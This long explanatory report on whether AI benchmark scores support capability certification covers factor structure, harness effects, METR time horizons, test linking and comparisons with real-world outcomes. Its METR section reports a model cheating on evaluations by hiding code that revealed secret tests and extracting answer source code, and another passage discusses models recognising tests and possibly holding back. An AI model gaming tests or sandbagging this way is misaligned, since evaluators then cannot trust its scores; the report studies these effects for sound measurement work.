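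The tests give different results partly because they use different criteria. A second dimension can be real and useful for prediction but too small for parallel analysis to keep. In the invented bug-fixing data, two factors explain the correlations perfectly, but parallel analysis would drop the second because its eigenvalue is only 1.0, no larger than random data from 80 systems would often produce.

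The three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks slightly more than predictions of the four work benchmarks, so the gain is not specific to economic ability. Each prediction of a work benchmark could also draw on the other three. To show that the four add something the other eight do not, Zhu would have had to leave out all four together, which the study did not do.

The predictive result is also fragile. It held for two kinds of linear regression but reversed for two methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance, although a general factor should do about as well as a plain average. Zhu acknowledges that these data determine the leading direction poorly. A certifier could reasonably conclude that a second dimension probably exists but could not identify it.

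Zhu reports failed tests as well as successful ones. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point fall the plan required. The interval for that fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the near miss means little. Zhu set the threshold after misreading the drop from 72% to 41% in Kearns's thesis as the effect of correcting for size, and admits the mistake. The plan appears from file records to predate the data by 59 minutes, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards.

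### Many benchmarks in one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and assumes one dimension from the start. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a common scale so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current equation, a form of item response theory in which whole benchmarks take the place of single tasks:

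expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*α*(*C* − *D*)])

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the scale is expected to rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Equal percentage-point gains on two tests therefore need not mean equal gains in capability.

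The index is useful for tracking progress over years because its scale continues after older benchmarks become too easy. It cannot show whether capability has one dimension, because the equation gives every model only one value. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field, and that developers can raise a model's value by optimising for particular benchmarks. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has 155 on the general index and 160 in mathematics, its mathematics scores are what one would expect from a model with a general value of 160.

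A certifier could use the index to choose which systems to test, but would still have to run the bug-fixing test, because systems with the same index do not all get the same score. Suppose the invented test had a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.12. A system with an index of 155 would then have an expected score of 86%, above the pass mark of 80%. If scores typically varied by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, Epoch's formula would give a spread of about 7 points around 86%, and roughly one in five such systems would score below 80%.

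### Why models make poor samples

Many AI models are versions of one another, so they form clusters. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing those they considered redundant, and Zhu's 421 usable configurations included only 89 distinct models with complete results. Models from different developers may also have learned from much of the same text, so they can share strengths and gaps that don't reflect how abilities are related. Developers choose which models to release, and may hold back those that did badly.

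Scores on two unrelated tasks can correlate because newer models do better on both. Suppose that fixing bugs and translating poetry had nothing else in common. If each correlated 0.8 with release date, they would correlate 0.64 with each other, as much as the average pair in Kearns's data. Adjusting for date removes this effect, but it also removes real improvement in any ability that the two tasks share. Comparing systems released at about the same time avoids some of the problem, and buyers usually choose among such systems, but it leaves fewer systems to compare.

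Developers seldom publish results for individual tasks, and this is the most avoidable limit on such testing. Without those results, outsiders cannot discover that the tasks in a deduction test group by which animal they mention, or check whether multi-file bugs form a group. Some object that future models could be trained on published tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can withhold some tasks, restrict access to approved researchers or publish after a delay. Others object to the extra work, but evaluators already have the responses and mostly need to convert, check and upload them.

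Factor analysis and item response theory need only a table of passes and failures, with code numbers in place of the tasks. For a certification test, such a table would reveal little to a developer. But it would not have explained the animal groups, because somebody had to look at the answers to do that. An independent reviewer would therefore also need confidential access to the tasks.

### One general factor or several

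The best argument for a single factor is that studies keep finding one. Average correlations between tests were 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's study, 0.64 in Kearns's and 0.79 in Zhu's, although the three used different tests and two quite different groups of models. A simple average of scores on other benchmarks predicted most of the variation in scores on professional and customer-service tasks. More computing power, better data and better training methods could plausibly produce a single factor, because they can improve many abilities together.

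But scores can rise together because of a common cause without reflecting a common ability. Health and wealth both improve as a country develops, but incomes would not be a sound basis for certifying a hospital. After Kearns controlled for model size, some pairs of tests correlated slightly negatively, and parallel analysis suggested six dimensions, up from five. Zhu's extra factors improved prediction even where they failed the structural rule. Particular systems can also have large gaps despite a strong general factor, because the factor describes how systems differ on average.

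The evidence favours using one number to rank systems in general, but checking the parts separately to certify a particular capability. Suppose the 170 passes in the bug-fixing test consist of 130 out of 145 simpler faults and 40 out of 55 complicated ones. The overall 85% then combines success rates of 90% and 73%. With only 55 complicated tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the lower rate runs from 60% to 83%, so the team cannot tell whether the true rate is above or below the pass mark. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take around 300 complicated tasks, more than the whole test now contains.

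## Testing whether a score keeps its meaning across systems, set-ups and time

Even with 300 complicated tasks, the bug-fixing team would have measured one system in one harness at one time. People who read a certificate will compare more widely. They will put the 85% next to a rival's 82%, and next year's results next to this year's. Such comparisons are sound only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that equal scores reflect equal capability across systems, test set-ups and dates. For a single task, the condition is:

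P(*y* = 1 | *θ*, *g*) = P(*y* = 1 | *θ*)

Here *y* is 1 if a system solves the task, *θ* is its ability, and *g* is its group, which might be a family of models, a harness or a year. Systems of equal ability should be equally likely to solve the task, whatever their group. A task that breaks this condition shows differential item functioning. For example, if a school arithmetic test includes a problem about cricket scores, pupils who follow cricket will solve it more often than pupils who are just as good at arithmetic but don't know the rules. A lower average for one group does not prove that the problem has this fault, because that group may be weaker at arithmetic.

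Correlations between kinds of fault can miss a failure of invariance. If a harness cost every model from one developer five points on all four kinds, the correlations among that developer's models would stay the same. To catch the shift, analysts add a starting level, *ν*, to the factor equation:

*x* = *ν* + *Lf* + *e*

Researchers fit the equation to each group and check whether the same tests belong to the same factors, then whether the loadings in *L* match, and then whether the starting levels in *ν* match. A researcher who only wants to know how capabilities relate can stop after checking the loadings. A certifier also needs equal starting levels, because a fixed pass mark applies to absolute scores.

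### Finding tasks that are unexpectedly hard for one family

In the invented example, the team has results from 80 other systems, and 30 of them use models from one developer. For each task, it sorts the systems into bands by how many of the remaining 199 tasks they solved, then compares the developer's systems with the others inside each band. One task gives these results:

| Share of the remaining tasks solved | This developer's systems that solve the task | Other systems that solve it |
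|---|---|---|
| 60–69% | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| 70–79% | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| 80–89% | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The usual summary is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which combines the bands:

OR = Σ(*S*₁*F*₂/*N*) / Σ(*F*₁*S*₂/*N*)

*S*₁ and *F*₁ are the successes and failures of the developer's systems in a band, *S*₂ and *F*₂ are those of the other systems, and *N* is the number of systems in the band. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Here it is 0.24, so the odds of success for the developer's systems are about a quarter of those for equally strong rivals. Their success rate is 30 points lower. One such task lowers their overall score by only 0.15 points, but ten would lower it by 1.5 points, enough to fail a system that should have scored 81%.

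If all 80 systems were independent, chance would produce a gap this large on fewer than 2% of tasks, or about three in 200. Systems from one developer are far from independent, so there will be more false alarms than that, and reviewers have to read each task with such a gap. The team repairs or drops the task if it depends on something outside the capability, such as a file format that the developer's editing tool handles badly. But if the gap arises because the task requires tracing a fault across files, which these models are worse at, the team keeps it, since that is part of fixing bugs.

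Next, the team reruns some systems from every family in another harness. If the gap disappears, the harness was probably causing it. Some months later, the team repeats the comparison on new tasks from the same blueprint. If the gap appears only on the old tasks, that suggests the other families had seen those tasks in training.

Matching on the overall score would not reveal a bias if every task were equally unfair to one family, because that family's systems would fall into lower score bands and look normal there. The team could detect the bias only with evidence from outside the test or from another harness.

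Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, already crosses models with harnesses when screening tasks for a collection called Harbor-Index. Three model families each attempt a task in two harnesses, one from the model's own developer and one common to all, with three trials per pairing. The task remains a candidate if at most 6 of the 18 trials succeed. Three trials per pairing are too few to detect differential functioning in a single task. The filter may also introduce it, because it keeps tasks that these three families happen to fail. A fourth family of equal ability would tend to do better on the remaining tasks.

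### Norms from people

The two groups can also be people and models. Many tests come with human norms, such as the score of a typical professional. These norms describe how people do on the tasks, and a model with the same score may lack untested skills that those people would normally have. Readers assume that equal scores mean equal abilities, which is often reasonable among people because their skills tend to occur together. For example, someone who can repair complex software can usually be trusted to notice that a child needs collecting from school. Leading AI agents overlooked that errand in 79.5% of cases in ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving emails and calendars, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

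The order of difficulty may also differ between people and models. In NIST's study, the question writers' difficulty labels hardly predicted which science questions would be hard for models. To claim that a system is "as good as a junior developer", a certifier would need to compare it with junior developers on each kind of task, with the same information and tools.

### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

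Recent evidence on harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The benchmark measures whether the model finishes and how few actions it needs. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same semi-private games.

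ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from earlier work. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took less than a third of the time with the Provider Adapter.

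The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2%, twice its result at low effort. In the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Someone who tested only the Standard harness would conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning effort to play these games, although it needs hardly any in the Provider Adapter.

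Astra's 62.7% score is evidence of how it compares with other models when all have the same minimal interface. Its 99.9% score is evidence of how well it plays with the features OpenAI designed for it. The second score matters more to a buyer who will use those features. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% as evidence that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is fair only for that configuration. Neither score establishes general intelligence. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, which much real work lacks.

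Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one. When both models ran on the Standard harness, Astra led by 55 points instead of 92. TNW had also published the faulty comparison.

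A fixed correction for the harness would not solve this. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's score. Similar features multiplied Astra's score by only 1.6, partly because it had no room left to improve. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes labelled results from both harnesses.

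Changing the harness can even change how models rank. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's. In a common harness, Fable 5 led by 80.4% to 78.2%. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the leaderboard does not show which model is better in either setting. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, reports a similar reversal on ShellBench, where Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but trailed it in Anthropic's Claude Code. On ShellBench, the choice of model generally mattered more than the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models. A certificate that names only the model would therefore become less informative as models improve.

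### METR's time horizon

Scoring rules can affect a result as much as harnesses do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a system is expected to complete in half of its attempts. An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, not to how long a system can work alone, and AI agents usually finish much faster than people.

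METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)])

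*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* were 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

METR's time horizon depends on how long tasks take humans, and those times may be biased. The professionals METR timed lacked the background an employee would have, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for real experts. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that these professionals are also a small and biased sample. If every time were too long by the same factor, trends in the horizon would still be accurate, but a claim about "an 8-hour task" would be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion after using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for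 AI changes with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The trouble with scoring came to a head in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did so at a higher detected rate than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. It hid code in its interim submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained, for example, and it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

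| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule rests on an assumption about what Sol would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure suits a claim about completing tasks within the rules, but it may understate ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out is neutral only if Sol cheated as readily on tasks it could solve as on tasks it could not. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

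METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The values depend on which attempts its reviewers caught and how it scored those attempts, and two of the values lie beyond the range its tasks cover. METR still judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR treats any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it used for Sol. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the system fails as well as tasks it solves. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, according to METR's notes on its release. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and that its estimate of 12 hours had an interval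 from 5 to 66 hours. Technical choices also affect the estimate more when the data stop before the success rate falls to 50%. METR found that correcting one error in its statistical model cut the time horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This happens before any system reaches 100%. Suppose two systems would fix 97% and 99% of the bugs that the invented test represents. The first fails three times as often, which matters to a firm that applies fixes automatically. But with 200 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference itself. A few faulty graders could also hide the difference completely.

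A test can saturate for one purpose and still work for another. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks were still far from saturated at 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about four hours at 80%, well within the range the tasks could measure reliably. Forecasters also estimate newer models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Naam describes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Among the models METR had tested, each gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. This method is less secure because it assumes the pattern continues where nobody has measured it.

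Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented newer METR results on 20 November 2026, warning in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks with far longer estimated human times, and some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human working time is evidently not a consistent measure of task difficulty for models across coding and work that calls for judgement.

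### Linking an old test to a new one

Making a test's tasks harder gives high-scoring systems room to improve again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Grok 4.5 scored 79.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 17.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.6% and 14.6%. With a pass mark of 75%, only Grok 4.5 would pass the old version, and neither model would pass the new one.

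Educational testers deal with this by linking, which means putting some of the same tasks, called anchors, in both forms of a test and using them to work out how scores on the two forms correspond. Suppose the bug-fixing team keeps 60 of its 200 tasks next year and replaces the other 140. It fits an item response theory model to each year's results separately, with zero set at the average ability of the systems tested that year. For simplicity, assume that all tasks in a group are equally hard and have a slope of 1.

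The old tasks, including the anchors, have a difficulty of 0 on the old scale. On the new scale, the anchors come out at −0.6 because the newer systems are stronger. To convert values from the new scale to the old one, the team adds 0.6, which moves the 140 new tasks from 0.1 to 0.7. A system that would just reach 80% on the old form has an ability of 1.39. It should solve 80% of the anchors and about 67% of the new tasks, or 141 of the 200, so the equivalent pass mark on the new form is 71%.

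All this depends on the anchors staying as hard as they were. If half of the apparent change of 0.6 came from models having seen the anchors in training, the team would overestimate the difficulty of the new tasks and set the mark at 71% instead of about 75%, making the certificate easier to get. The team therefore has to keep the anchors private, spread them across all four kinds of fault, and check them for differential functioning between the two years.

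Unlike schools, AI testers can run an unchanged old model on both forms of a test without the first run affecting the second. METR did something like this in January, when it re-estimated earlier models on a larger suite and new infrastructure. It attributed most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and random noise, and a small share to the infrastructure. Routine maintenance needs the same care. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a maintenance release that removed eight of 74 tasks and revised twenty. The other 46 could serve as anchors if they still represent the whole test.

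### Scores that understate capability

Comparisons also fail when testers put more effort into drawing out one system's ability than another's. Sol's score tripled without any change to the model, so the first score reflected under-elicitation and was too low to support any claim about what the model could do at its best. If a team spends three weeks tuning a harness for one developer's model and runs a rival model with default settings, the difference in scores partly reflects the team's tuning. For a fair comparison, testers can either put equal effort into each system or use the best configuration each developer can supply, and the certificate should state which approach they used.

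A model may also respond differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR noted that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. Such reasoning does not prove that a score is wrong, and a model that recognises a test might try harder or hold back. But the claim is about ordinary use, so testers should compare results on tasks that look like tests with results on similar tasks that look like everyday work, and read the logs where the results differ.

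### When a construct is stable enough

A construct is stable enough to certify when the conclusion people will act on stays the same under every change the claim treats as irrelevant. For the bug-fixing certificate, that conclusion is whether a system clears 80%. The team should list these changes before it sees any results.

| Change | What the team requires |
|---|---|
| Another run, or fresh tasks from the same blueprint | The same conclusion, within sampling error |
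| Bug reports reworded with the same information | The same conclusion |
| Another family of models of the kind already tested | No sizeable gap left after matching on ability |
| Another defensible rule for scoring doubtful passes | The same conclusion, or no verdict |
| Another harness that the claim allows | The same conclusion |
| Replacement tasks of a different difficulty | A linking study before anyone applies the pass mark |
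| A harness with new memory, tools or budget | A new validation |
| New kinds of fault, or new weights | A new validation |
| A new kind of system, or scores close to the ceiling | A new validation, with harder tasks if necessary |

METR's figures for Sol, for example, support the claim that its horizon is longer than four hours whichever scoring rule is used, since even the lowest interval starts at five hours. The claim that it is longer than 40 hours depends on the scoring rule, because METR's usual one gives 11.3 hours.

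The team can start a new validation from the first of Kane's inferences that the change affects. If the hidden checks are new, the team has to re-examine the scoring inference and every inference after it, but new kinds of fault do not affect how the old tasks are scored.

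## Comparing test scores with performance outside the test

So far the bug-fixing team has checked only the test's tasks, graders, structure and stability. In the extrapolation step of its argument, the team also claims that a system will fix a similar share of the bugs in firms' own projects. To support that claim, it needs criterion evidence, which shows how far scores agree with or predict an outcome measured outside the test. A firm choosing a system today for next year's work needs predictive evidence, which uses an outcome measured later, although concurrent evidence, which uses an outcome measured at about the same time as the test, is available sooner.

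### Planning the comparison

The team first chooses an outcome that firms would care about even if the test did not exist. Another benchmark is unsuitable because two coding benchmarks may have similar tasks, graders and exposure in training, so their scores may agree for reasons unrelated to performance at work. The predictive test in *One Capability or Many?* has this limitation because it predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores.

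In the invented example, the outcome is the share of newly reported bugs for which a firm's developer accepts the system's fix and nobody reopens the report within 60 days. Three firms randomly assign incoming bugs to 12 systems with widely varying test scores, and the developers do not know which system wrote which fix. Each system uses the same version and harness as it did in the test, because otherwise a gap between score and outcome might come from the harness. Before seeing any results, the team records the outcome, the systems and the method of analysis. Otherwise, it could try merged fixes, time saved and customer complaints in turn, and report whichever matched the scores best.

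Suppose the results fit this line, with a typical miss of 9 percentage points:

accepted share = 0.8 × score − 8

The fitted line predicts that a system with a test score of 85% will get about 60% of its fixes accepted. The correlation between score and outcome is 0.8, but with only 12 systems to fit the line, the 95% range for one new system runs from about 38% to 82%. The test would be decent at ranking systems but poor at predicting a firm's results, so the team has to report the size of the prediction errors and where they occur, as well as the correlation. If the line overestimates results mainly at the firm with the oldest code, the certificate should include a warning for buyers with old code.

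### How a real relation can disappear

A weak correlation does not always mean a weak test. For a straight line, the correlation is

*r* = *bs* / √(*b*²*s*² + *e*²)

where *b* is the slope, *s* is the standard deviation of the test scores and *e* is the typical miss. In the example, *b* is 0.8, *s* is 15 points and *e* is 9 points, which gives 0.8. Now suppose the team had studied only systems above the pass mark, whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The slope and the misses stay the same, but the correlation drops to 0.41. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it is hard to avoid in AI because firms rarely deploy systems that did badly. The remedy is to include some weak systems in the study, even though nobody would certify them.

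An unreliable outcome measure also lowers the correlation. If developers judged fixes so inconsistently that half of the recorded variation was noise, the correlation of 0.41 would fall further, to 0.29. With 12 systems, the 95% interval around that figure runs from about −0.34 to 0.74, and a careless reader could conclude that the test has no predictive value. The team can estimate the noise by having two developers judge the same sample of fixes.

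### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

METR made the closest real comparison to the one the team needs. It asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

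The 68% acceptance rate for human patches indicates how noisy maintainers' decisions are. METR corrected for this noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The corrected rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points lower before the correction. The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones, which is plausible but untested. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

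Whether a rejected patch counts against a test depends on what the test is claimed to measure. Some rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code. These are scoring errors, and SWE-bench's faulty tasks probably contributed to them. Maintainers rejected other patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The invented team left tidiness out of its definition, so these rejections would not show that its test fails to measure bug-fixing. They would still matter to a firm, because its developers would have to tidy the code or send it back. The team should therefore record why developers reject each fix, and compare the test score with both the number of fixes that worked and the number that developers accepted.

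GPT-5's patches had substantially lower code quality than the Anthropic models' patches. Two systems with the same test score might therefore have different acceptance rates.

Each model in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review. Better prompting might have fixed many of the problems, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they would normally have. The study is good evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates how many patches a project would accept without changes, but much weaker evidence about what the same models could do with a second attempt.

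### Research that a program cannot score

A program can't check the quality of research the way it can check a bug fix, so most tests of AI research ability set tasks with a number to improve, such as the training speed of a small model. Agents have beaten human experts on some of these. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to real research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and computing time to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

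The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashing machines and writing complete papers. But the study's researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and when AI reviewers criticised the drafts, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both runs finished with more than half of the model credits unspent. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness ended similarly, so the failure was probably not specific to one model or harness.

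Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Unlike METR's maintainers, they did not grade blind with human-written work mixed in. Blind conference review would remove that bias, but its decisions are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

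Restricted range also limits this comparison. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, which matched the human verdicts. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not determine whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad or would reject everything.

A certifier could use high scores on automatically graded research tasks to support a claim about a system's research engineering, but not a claim that it does research, at least until somebody shows that such scores predict judgements like these.

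### When the outcome belongs to a person

Regulators often worry more about what people can do with a model than about what it can do alone. Testing this requires a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that a difference in results can be attributed to the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together simulate reverse genetics, the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

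Hong and colleagues chose models for their study based on biology benchmark scores, and leading models had outperformed experts on tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. No formula converts such scores into a completion rate for novices, so the closest available prediction comes from surveyed experts and experienced forecasters. Beforehand, they expected 27% of novices with models to finish the three core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual rates were 5.2% with models (4 of 77) and 6.6% without (5 of 76).

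The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut completion to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. There were only nine completions in total, too few to distinguish the groups reliably, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

People with models did better on finer measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (*p* = 0.059). More of them also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

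This null result therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, or even a doubling, but it does make a very large benefit unlikely for novices like these using those models. It doesn't show how much the models would help trained biologists or practised users, or how much later models would help anyone. It also doesn't show whether the benchmarks rank models correctly, because participants could switch freely between models and the trial gave one combined result for all the models.

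Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions, while novices may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer, and the models often gave wrong genetic sequences for the cloning task. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill that is hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. Either way, a model could answer biology questions as well as an expert without making novices competent.

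### Developers' output with AI tools

Records of software work show larger gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise was company-wide. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, is an increase by a factor of 1.46.

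Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted the tools gave smaller average gains, of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The outcome measure also became less strict during the study, because a change merged in 2026 had passed a weaker check than one merged in 2024. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. The share that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is somewhat reassuring, but that figure would miss faults nobody had noticed.

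*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows AI-assisted coding from writing code to people using the software. The study matched over 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, was associated with 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), 50% more projects worked on and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

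Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. For a hypothetical stage that weights AI output *A* and human effort *H* equally, the stage's output would be

*Y* = (0.5*A*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling *A* raises *Y* by 21%, and increasing *A* without limit raises *Y* by only 26%. The data are observational and exclude software that firms write for internal use, for which the elasticity may differ.

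Both studies measure the combined performance of people, tools and organisations, so neither isolates a model's capability. Releases could rise by only 30% because the model writes poor code, or because it writes excellent code that waits for a reviewer. He and colleagues could not isolate the effect of new models either, because a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. A certifier can use such studies for the last step of the argument, whether a firm gains from acting on a score, but they would be poor evidence of whether the bug-fixing test measures bug-fixing.

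### What a sound trial requires

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials in which people work with or without AI. Several apply to any comparison of scores with outcomes. Before they start, researchers should register the plan publicly, name one primary outcome and calculate the sample size they need. They should fix the model version, track who actually used the AI, give both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and have graders judge the work without knowing which group produced it.

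Hong and colleagues registered their trial and its primary outcome in advance, blinded the people who assessed the samples, and blocked AI tools in the internet group, where only four people reported using them occasionally. But new models, including GPT-5, became available to participants partway through, so the result applies to access to that summer's models as a group, not to any single model.

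The small sample was the larger weakness. The guidelines recommend a *p*-value below 0.005 for claiming a new effect of AI. At that threshold, a trial would need roughly 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is about seven times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A laboratory trial that large may never happen, which is a good reason to choose an outcome that more people can reach.

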